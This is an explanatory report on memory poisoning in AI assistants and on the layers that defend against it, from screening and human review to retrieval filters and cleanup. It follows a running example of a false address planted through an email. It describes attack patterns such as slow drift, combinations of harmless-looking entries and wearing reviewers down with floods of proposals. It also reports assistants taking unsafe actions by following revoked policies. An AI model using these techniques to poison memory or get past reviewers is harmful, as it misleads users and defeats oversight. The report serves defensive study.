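Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 memories and 10 of them are hostile. The screen flags 67.67 per cent of hostile entries and 1 per cent of harmless ones, as PromptArmor did on MPBench. Those rates are for incoming text, not proposed memories, so the example is only an illustration.

Hostile and flagged: 10 × 0.6767 ≈ 7

Harmless and flagged: 990 × 0.01 ≈ 10

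The next table gives the resulting piles, and repeats the calculation with PromptArmor's 42.50 per cent rate for weak-signal attacks.

| | All attacks | Weak-signal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals flagged | 17 | 14 |
| Hostile entries among them | 7 | 4 |
| Proposals not flagged | 983 | 986 |
| Hostile entries among them | 3 | 6 |

About two in five of the 17 flagged proposals are hostile, so each is worth a phone call. Only about one in 300 of the 983 unflagged proposals is hostile. A reviewer who approved all the unflagged proposals without reading them would store three hostile entries, but she would be right 99.7 per cent of the time and would have no reason from experience to read more carefully.

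With weak-signal attacks, most of the hostile entries are in the unflagged pile. They are still rare there, at about one in 170.

Few proposals are flagged because PromptArmor seldom flags harmless text. A screen with CommandSans's original rates would flag about 451 proposals to catch five hostile ones. The results also depend on the assumed share of hostile entries, and nobody knows the real share. If one proposal in 1,000 were hostile, a screen with PromptArmor's rates would flag about 11 proposals, and on average 6 per cent of them would be hostile.

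### Why the two error rates cannot simply be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply the screen's miss rate by the reviewer's. If the screen misses 32 per cent of hostile entries and the reviewer misses 20 per cent, then only about 6 per cent should get past both. But this assumes that the reviewer is just as good at catching the entries that the screen missed as she is at catching the rest. The correct calculation is:

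P(both miss) = P(screen misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the screen missed)

Suppose the reviewer would approve two of the ten hostile entries if she worked alone. They are probably the most plausible ones, such as a new address in a friendly email with no odd wording, and the screen is likely to miss them too. If it does, the combined miss rate is 20 per cent instead of 6.

The user may also catch exactly the false preferences that the screen misses, so the two together could do better than multiplying their error rates suggests. A developer can find out only by testing reviewers on entries that the screen passed, with the screen in place, because the screen may also change how carefully people read.

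### Rare targets

No published trial appears to have tested how well people spot poisoned memories among true ones. The nearest study of memory gating, *What should AI forget?* (2026), addressed privacy rather than false entries: 15 people tried a system that kept sensitive conversations out of an assistant's memory. Evidence on reviewers therefore has to come from other tasks.

Reviewing the unflagged memory writes resembles tasks in which people look for something rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them on average. They missed a smaller share when half the images showed cancerous cells. The students knew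 the proportion in advance, and the researchers attribute the effect to a bias towards the common answer rather than to random slips.

Hostile entries in the unflagged pile are about 30 times rarer than that. The 51.1 per cent figure doesn't apply to memories, because a user can look up the source of an entry, while a student can't look up a cell. The direction of the effect probably does apply, since earlier research also found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

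Adding reviewers may not help. If each of three people is right with probability p and they decide independently, the majority is right with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The students' average success rate on the rare cells was 0.489. At that rate, the calculated success rate for a majority vote is 0.484, slightly worse than for one person. In the experiment, the miss rate at 10 per cent prevalence also rose as the majority vote included more people.

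A company could instead block an entry if any one of three reviewers objects. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a hostile entry only 13 per cent of the time (0.511³). A shared bias would make the real rate higher. The rule would also block more true entries.

### Approval prompts and warnings

An experiment on assistants' actions gives some reason to doubt that people will review the flagged pile well, even though it is short and has a high share of hostile entries. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

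People who reviewed all 18 actions approved the seven that went too far 40.3 per cent of the time. In another group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in this group still approved those seven 46.1 per cent of the time.

The difference between the groups is small and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list helped. The prompts described each action the same way for both groups. People might have rejected more actions if the prompts had included the model's reason for passing the action on.

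Not every approval was a mistake. More than 80 per cent of people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, but they would gain nothing from a false address. Participants in every group felt highly in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of an approval gate.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings more directly. In the study, 303 people worked with assistants that the researchers had secretly manipulated, in nine scenarios, three of which involved memory. The researchers then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. The table gives the share who answered yes or were unsure.

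| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the user when output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the difference between 20 and 25 per cent means little. Still, three-quarters of people noticed nothing even when an alert had stopped their work. Someone assigned to review memories should do better, because these participants were trying to finish other work.

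Technical knowledge didn't protect people. In a scenario where poisoned reference material made a coding assistant recommend a malicious package, none of the IT professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. The groups were small, but sending a doubtful entry to the IT department may help less than expected unless someone there checks it.

Li and colleagues also found that warnings often increased people's trust in the assistant, because the warnings seemed like a sign of openness. They recommend warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. For Dana's address, the warning could include the phone number the user already has for her.

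The user's own memory is another weak point. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remember which ideas came from them and which came from an AI. Participants wrongly recognised about 29 per cent of ideas they had never seen. A user may therefore sometimes believe she told the assistant something that was in fact invented, especially if the statement is vague.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic name it as a core weakness of asking users to confirm each action.

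*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of assistants damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files; a few reports involved both. The reports leave out cases where a prompt prevented damage, so they can't show how often review works. They do show that some people respond to constant prompts by turning them off, which removes the protection.

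Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the problem with a simulated reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests she has already read:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. She makes no mistakes up to C requests, then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 per cent.

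With a capacity of 50, this reviewer would catch between two and three of the 10 hostile entries if she read all 1,000 proposals in random order. If the software put the 17 flagged proposals first, she would catch between seven and eight. Almost all of the gain comes from reading the flagged proposals before she tires, and she would still miss most of the hostile entries among the unflagged proposals.

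Turan chose the shape of this curve and didn't fit it to real people. It also assumes a single sitting, whereas a private user might receive 1,000 proposals over many months. So the simulation doesn't establish how many entries a person can review, but it shows how sending everything to a person can be less safe than sending less if reliability falls with workload. In Turan's own tests on 125 actions by coding assistants, with the same capacity, 39 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything. At the best setting, the reviewer saw 72 per cent of all actions, and 22 per cent of the dangerous ones got through.

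Someone who can trigger many harmless proposals could tire the reviewer before the false one arrives. In another simulation, with a capacity of 25, a policy that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer let a hidden attack through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a policy that sent 26 per cent, no attacks got through until there had been about 100 harmless actions. A daily limit on how many proposals one sender can trigger would be a sensible protection.

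### Memories from an assistant's own work

A cautious screen can still leave people with a lot to read. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) studied memories that AI agents proposed from traces, the records of their own earlier work. Several agents may repeat a claim because they all read the same outdated note, and a system that counts repetitions would treat this as strong evidence.

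The GovMem screen groups observations that share a source, prompt or tool before counting the support for a claim. It also looks for evidence against the claim and checks whether the claim applies as widely as the memory states. It then promotes the memory (stores it without review), rejects it, or sends it to a person.

The study's two main measures are:

- **False promotion rate:** the share of automatically stored memories that human labellers considered unsafe to store.
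- **Review burden:** the share of all proposed memories that the screen sends to a person.

The researchers compared several rules on 120 proposals from their own projects. A rule that checked only the source and scope of each claim had a false promotion rate of 0.371 and a review burden of 0.042. GovMem lowered the false promotion rate to 0.032 but raised the review burden to 0.692.

The low rate is based on a single error among 31 stored memories. On the 35 proposals the researchers held back from development, GovMem's false promotion rate was 0.111, which is consistent with one error in nine. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.375, so the true rate could be little better than the simpler rule's.

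The review burden was 83 of the 120 proposals. The published rates imply that about 37 of these were safe to store and 46 were not. A reviewer has good reason to stay alert when about half of the proposals she reads are unsafe, a much higher share than among the 983 unflagged proposals. But she has to read more than two-thirds of what the assistant proposes.

A much simpler rule, which sent every proposal without independent support to a person, did about as well as GovMem. It had a false promotion rate of 0.033 and a review burden of 0.492. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat it.

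They also had two people judge 133 high-impact proposals from coding agents outside their own projects. After settling disagreements, the two reviewers rejected 114, marked 19 for further review, and found none safe to promote automatically. The sample was not random. An earlier version of the screen had promoted more than half of these proposals despite signs that they were unsafe, so the result doesn't mean that agents never propose good memories.

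The two reviewers gave the same label to only 58.6 per cent of these proposals before they settled their differences. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious proposal or review it further, and the two never both wanted to store the same proposal. People may therefore agree more readily on which proposals to keep out of memory than on what to do with them next.

These results concern ordinary errors, not attacks. For example, many of the bad proposals treated routine output from testing software as proof that a fix had worked. GovMem's error rate could be higher against deliberate attacks. The researchers prepared a test of whether wrongly stored memories cause harm later, but they have not run it.

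### Harm that no single entry shows

Besides failing to recognise a false entry, a reviewer can miss an attack whose harm comes from several entries together. She could read each entry carefully and still find nothing wrong.

Suppose one proposed memory states that the records office should receive a copy of each contract, and another, three weeks later, gives a new address for the office. Each looks routine on its own, but if both are approved, the assistant will send a copy of every contract to a stranger at that address.

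*MemIncept* describes an attack of this kind, in which several ordinary-looking requests create memories that influence the assistant only in combination. It reports success rates close to those of openly hostile entries and concludes that filters and people struggle to flag the memories. The attacker sends requests directly to the assistant, which takes more access than sending someone an email.

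*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that, when approving an action, the information needed to judge it may lie outside the action itself. A reviewer can't check every combination of memories, because in a store of 200 entries, one new memory forms 200 new pairs and 19,900 new groups of three. The software can narrow the search by showing existing entries that mention the same person, address or procedure as the new one.

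Slow drift is a series of small changes, each acceptable alone, that lead to a result the user would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. A memory about who may receive contracts might change from "Dana" to "Dana and her deputy", then to "Dana's team", and later to "Dana's team and its contractors". Each proposal looks like a small change when compared only with the previous version, but comparing it with the last version the user wrote herself would show how far the permission has moved.

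In an article republished by Stuff, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that covered 2,614 simulated sequences of attack steps on assistants with memory. Slow-drift attacks and attacks that waited for a trigger could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An assistant's behaviour could also look more worrying at one stage and less so at the next before the attack succeeded, so one reassuring check doesn't show that the danger has passed.

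The article gives no detection rates, and the checks examined the assistant's behaviour, not a person's decisions about proposed memories. There is a reasonable case for reviewing memories over time, but nobody has measured how much it would help a human reviewer.

*remembering more* offers some indirect support. It studies risk that grows as an assistant accumulates memories, and its experiments with randomised order suggest that the risk comes mainly from the accumulated content, not its order. If planted memories behave similarly, a user could find some of the danger by occasionally reviewing the whole store, even if she missed it as the entries arrived.

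### Making review manageable

The software can batch proposals and present them together, perhaps once a week. This interrupts the user less often, and if the software groups entries by subject, the user may see the contract rule and the new address for the records office side by side. An attacker can still spread the entries over several weeks, so each group should include what memory already contains on that subject. A button that approves the whole batch would undo most of the benefit. Batching also delays true memories. This hardly matters for a taste in music, but a note about tomorrow's meeting could be saved too late to be useful.

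The best use of a reviewer's time seems to be checking high-stakes entries more closely, meaning those that would change a contact, a payment detail or a procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 proposals are high-stakes and that these include 8 of the 10 hostile entries. About one in six of the entries the user reviews closely would then be hostile. An attacker couldn't avoid this review with plausible wording, because entries are selected by what they would change. The other two hostile entries, perhaps false brand preferences, would get less attention.

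The software should screen entries by fixed type where it can, flagging any change to an email address, for example, because judgements of risk vary. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Epping and colleagues have evidence that such tests can also improve performance. On a medical labelling platform, 20 per cent of the ordinary images were cancerous, and people missed fewer of these when 50 per cent of the test images, which came with feedback, were cancerous than when 20 per cent were. A company with dedicated reviewers could mix in false memories in the same way, provided the software can never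 store them. A private user would probably find the tests annoying.

Munirathinam's memorywire has an optional feature that, after a set number of consistent decisions about one pattern of request, automatically allows similar requests and logs each one. This removes the reviewer's dullest work, but it relies on consistent decisions also being well judged. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

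Unflagged entries make the problem worse. If one entry in 300 is hostile, the chance that 20 consecutive entries are harmless is about 94 per cent. A careful reviewer would therefore usually approve all 20, and so would someone who approves everything without reading it. An attacker could also send several true updates until the software treats the pattern as trustworthy, and then send a false one.

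Asking users to write their own rules in advance may not reduce the work much either. A third group in Yan's experiment could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went beyond the task, they approved 66.8 per cent of them. Most of the unwanted actions in this group therefore went ahead with the user's approval, and only 15 of 148 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

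Automatic approval is reasonable for entries that do little damage if they are false, such as a preferred font. Each automatic approval rule should cover one narrow type of entry from one source and expire after a few months. For addresses, payment details and procedures, the software should require the user's approval every time, even if the user has approved many before.

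## Protection after a memory has been approved

Suppose the screen passed the false address for Dana and the user approved it without phoning her. The address is now an ordinary entry in long-term memory, but it has done no harm yet. A second screen can still keep it out of the assistant's context, and the user can still refuse to let the assistant send the first message to it. If neither happens, someone has to notice the mistake and clean up the memory store.

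### Screening at retrieval

AM-Sentry, whose admission policies screen proposed memories, also has a screen that runs whenever the assistant retrieves stored ones. A language model compares each retrieved entry with the user's current request. Torres and colleagues have it drop an entry in any of four cases:

- The entry is not directly relevant to the request.
- It contains instructions or rules of behaviour.
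- It comes from an untrusted outside source and makes a claim that nobody can verify.
- It contradicts trusted information.

The model also weighs the source, so an instruction from a trusted source can stay.

When the user asks the assistant to send Dana a contract, the false address is relevant and contains no instructions. The third rule should still block it because it came from a stranger's email. The fourth should too, if the address the user entered in March is still in memory.

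But the user's approval can disable both rules. If the software changes the entry's source from "outside email" to "user" when she accepts it, the third rule no longer applies. If it also deletes the March address, the new address no longer contradicts anything. If the software keeps the original label, though, the screen might block a real new address that the user had checked by phone. The software should therefore record both where the claim came from and how the user confirmed it.

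Torres and colleagues tested the screen only in combination with their admission policies. They came closest to testing it alone when they combined it with S1, which admits memories based only on usefulness and lets most attacks in. With the screen added, S1 did about as well as the stricter S2, which suggests that the screen was stopping many attacks that S1 had stored.

With S3, the strictest policy, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks on average changed the assistant's behaviour, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where 20 per cent did. It is tempting to compare the 12 per cent with the 15 per cent that S3 let into memory on its own. However, the first figure counts completed attacks and the second counts stored ones. Without any defence, about 60 per cent of retrieved attacks changed behaviour, so S3 alone might have allowed about this many to succeed:

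0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

The screen may therefore have added little to S3 on the three more capable models. It probably helped more on Llama, where S3 had stored 77 per cent of the attacks, although Llama was also less likely to act on what it retrieved.

Adding the screen cost about as little usefulness as the stricter admission policies did.

### Comparing memories with each other

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, check what each memory would lead the assistant to do. One of their examples, an entry telling the assistant always to prioritise urgent-looking emails, seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives marked urgent. They cite an earlier benchmark in which language models missed 66 per cent of poisoned entries, often because the entries looked harmless on their own.

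A-MemGuard works in four steps:

1. The software retrieves several memories related to the user's request.
2. For each memory separately, the assistant's model explains how that memory bears on the request. The software reduces the explanation to a chain of things and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. It scores how far each path diverges from the others and drops the memories whose paths diverge too much.
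4. It saves each rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate store. If a later plan resembles a lesson, the assistant has to reconsider the plan.

In symbols, the software keeps memory i if:

S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ

Here ρᵢ is the path from that memory, P is the set of all the paths, S is the divergence score and τ is the threshold.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95 per cent, and by over 97 per cent on healthcare tasks where the attacker could place entries in memory directly. It cut the success of indirect attacks made through queries, as in MINJA, by more than 60 per cent. That result is more relevant to an outsider who sends an email, although such a person usually cannot query the assistant either. A-MemGuard also kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of the defences they compared.

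Torres and colleagues object that the method does not suit memories made up of single facts, because these have no comparable reasoning paths. Suppose the assistant retrieves Dana's new address, a note that she handles contracts and a note that she prefers morning meetings. Only one of these concerns her address, so the method has nothing to compare it with. If several older entries mention her March address, the method could reject a false new address, but it would also reject a real one. Torres and colleagues did not run A-MemGuard, but their argument seems right for contact details.

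The method also depends on most of the retrieved memories being accurate, as Wei and colleagues assume. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, which proposes the rival defence SENTINEL, A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent false entries to form a majority. In the example of Dana's address, the assistant could create a false majority without further action by the attacker, since each message it sends to the address may leave another record.

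In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das try to detect coordinated entries from their metadata as well as their content. This might expose many entries from a few accounts, but it is unlikely to catch a single false email, which involves no coordination.

### Limiting what a memory may authorise

If the assistant only displays Dana's address, the user can still notice that it is wrong, but once the assistant has sent a contract there, it is too late. A sensible rule would therefore let stored text inform an answer but require fresh confirmation for a payment, a deletion or a message to a new address. The user's earlier approval of the memory should not count as confirmation, because she agreed only to store the address, not to send a contract to it.

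Before the first message to a new address, the software would show the user the full address, the email it came from and the address she last wrote to. By then she would know which document was at risk, and that may make her more careful than when she approved the memory. But she may still believe the false email or, like many people in Yan's experiment, approve too readily.

If the software treats an address as familiar after the first message, the confirmation prompt protects only that message. That may be acceptable for ordinary mail, but payments and deletions should need confirmation every time.

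The software could show fewer confirmation prompts if it considered where an address came from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user sends 200 messages a month, 10 of them to new addresses, and types 6 of those addresses herself. Confirming every message would take 200 prompts, and confirming every new address would take 10. Confirming only new addresses that came from memory or outside text would take 4. To do this, the software would have to track where the address came from as well as who requested the message.

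Rules that ignore an action's origin can miss many dangerous actions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave assistants decoy tools and a memory containing both an old, permissive policy and the current rule that replaced it. Without a defence, the assistants called a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left this number unchanged and reduced confirmed data leaks only from nine to seven. It refused a command in only nine runs, because the old policy permitted actions that the guardrail did not classify as dangerous. Keeping the old policy out of the assistant's context reduced the runs with a dangerous tool call to eight.

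Shen and colleagues also cite TMA-NM, a design with machine-checked guarantees that ties a memory's authority to its origin when the memory is written. Under such a rule, a stranger's email could not determine who receives a contract, even if the assistant reworded the email. The rule would also block real changes of address until someone with enough authority confirmed them. It would not protect a user who gave the false address her authority by approving it, because a proof can show only that the software follows the rule.

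### Revoking a false entry

Suppose Dana phones to ask where the contract is, and the user tells the assistant that the new address is wrong. Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. This preserves the history, but it works only if retrieval excludes marked entries.

Shen and colleagues tested this in five systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, langmem and cognee. Each memory held a revoked policy and its replacement, such as an old rule that personal data may go to outside vendors and a new one that forbids it. An assistant then answered an ordinary question by choosing a safe or an unsafe action. The researchers ran nine scenarios on nine models, ten times each, for 810 trials per system. The revoked policies came from the organisation, not an attacker, so the results apply to planted memories only by analogy.

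The table shows the results when the researchers wrote both policies directly into the store and made sure the old one carried its mark.

| System | Unsafe actions, no defence | Unsafe actions, store-level filter |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, default settings | 358 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
| Mem0, with its expiry filter turned off | 341 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
| Both | 699 of 1,620 | 0 of 1,620 |

The store-level filter leaves out entries marked as revoked. Mem0 does this by default, and there were no unsafe actions with its normal settings. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate of unsafe actions only from 43.1 to 37.2 per cent, because nothing in the retrieved text indicated which policy was outdated.

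The filter works only if the old policy has been marked. When the researchers instead supplied the change as ordinary text, as a user correcting an address in conversation would, Mem0, langmem and cognee marked the old policy in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six. Zep does not expose the mark to applications, so they cannot filter by it.

To cover such cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for conflicting entries and withholds the older one. When updates were in ordinary text, the guard reduced unsafe actions on Zep only from 364 to 315 out of 810, and it sometimes withheld facts that were still current.

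Withholding the older entry would also be wrong for Dana, because the false address is newer than the true one. The user should save the March address again as a new, confirmed entry, so the true address is the most recent.

### How the assistant's own notes bring a fact back

The assistant may also have saved a note of its own, such as "sent the contract to Dana at dana@newfirm.example". Revoking the original entry does not mark this note as invalid.

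Shen and colleagues measured the effect on Graphiti. After an assistant had taken an unsafe action because of a revoked policy, they stored its decision and gave new assistants related tasks. When they stored the decision directly as a current entry, 71.6 per cent of assistants chose the unsafe action on the first of these tasks and 83.1 per cent did on the third, even with the store-level filter on. The filter removed the revoked policy but not the decision, because the decision was stored as current.

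The problem was much smaller when Graphiti processed the decision in its normal way. It stored only 43 of 358 such notes and automatically marked 21 of those as outdated. With the filter on, the unsafe rate was 7.5 per cent on the first later task and 12.8 per cent on the third. A system designed to log the assistant's decisions is therefore at greater risk than one that saves them selectively.

### Finding and removing the copies

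To recover from the false address, the user or an administrator has to look beyond the entry she approved:

1. Quarantine every entry that came from the false email.
2. Search memory, including summaries and skills, for the address itself.
3. Check what the assistant saved in any session that retrieved one of those entries.
4. Restore the true address, then ask for a draft to Dana and check the recipient.

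None of this recalls a contract that the assistant has already sent, so the user also needs the log of outgoing messages.

Deletion usually works once someone knows which entry is bad. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted entry from memory and repeated the retrieval, more than 90 per cent of the poisoned responses became clean at three of their difficulty levels.

Finding the entry is harder. In *MemSecBench*, a general request to repair memory, with no hint about which entry was false, succeeded in 56.1 per cent of poisoned cases. A repair succeeded only if the assistant removed or corrected the false content and kept all the true memories it was supposed to keep. Each repair started before the assistant had acted on the planted entry, so the test did not include notes from later use of that entry, which would make repair harder.

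A record of each entry's source makes the search easier. Munirathinam tested this with PurgeBench, his benchmark for cleaning a poisoned store. It plants 30 hostile entries of five kinds: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. It then scores a recovery procedure as follows:

RC = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

ER measures how much of the poison the procedure removes, UR measures how much useful memory it keeps, and RR measures how well it prevents the poison from returning. A procedure that does nothing scores zero, as does one that wipes the whole store.

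Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. It removed four of the five kinds of poisoned entry (direct, laundered, dormant and procedural). If the five kinds are equally common, its ER is 0.8, and it would have scored about 0.89 with no other losses. The actual score was lower, so deletion by source also lost some useful memory, let some poison return, or both. Deleting by individual sender or message would probably preserve more true entries than deleting everything from outside.

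OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036. Its detectors look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, and a plausible false fact contains neither.

In an entangled entry, hostile text sits inside a true memory from a trusted source. For example, an entry might correctly state that Dana handles contracts but give a false address for her. No procedure removed the entangled entries without also damaging the rest of the store. Deleting such an entry loses the true fact, so memorywire's recovery tool quarantines entangled entries for a person to review. The tool's deletions are reversible by default, and an administrator can preview them first.

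Munirathinam created both memorywire and PurgeBench, so the scores need independent confirmation.

### Failures that several layers share

Each layer covers some failures of the earlier ones, but has its own weakness.

| Layer | What it can still stop | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval screen | The false address entering the context | Approval has changed the source label and removed the old address |
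| Consensus check | A memory that leads to an unusual action | The memory is a single fact, or false copies are in the majority |
| Fresh confirmation | The first message to the address | The user still believes the email |
| Limits by origin | Outside text choosing a recipient | The entry has the wrong origin or too much authority |
| Store-level filter | Use of an entry marked as revoked | The mark is missing, or a copy has none |
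| Deletion by source | Other entries from the same email | A trusted entry contains the false address |

The retrieval screen, limits by origin and deletion by source all rely on the source label, so a wrong label can defeat all three at once. If the software relabels the false address as the user's own statement, all three may treat it as trustworthy. Another check that relies on the same label would not help.

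The approval gate and fresh confirmation both depend on what the user believes about Dana. The user can get new information by calling Dana, while a second prompt may only repeat the first question.

False preferences never trigger a confirmation, and the user may not realise there is anything to clean up.

A second assistant that reads the same memory is not an independent check. Shen and colleagues had one assistant act and another, which did not see the first one's answer, decide which action the policy required. When the first chose the unsafe action, the second chose it too in 341 of 354 runs. It still did so in 294 of 360 runs without the first assistant's note in memory. There were no unsafe actions in 810 runs when the store-level filter was applied to every assistant's reads. An application that filtered only the first assistant's reads would leave the second exposed to the same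 revoked policy.
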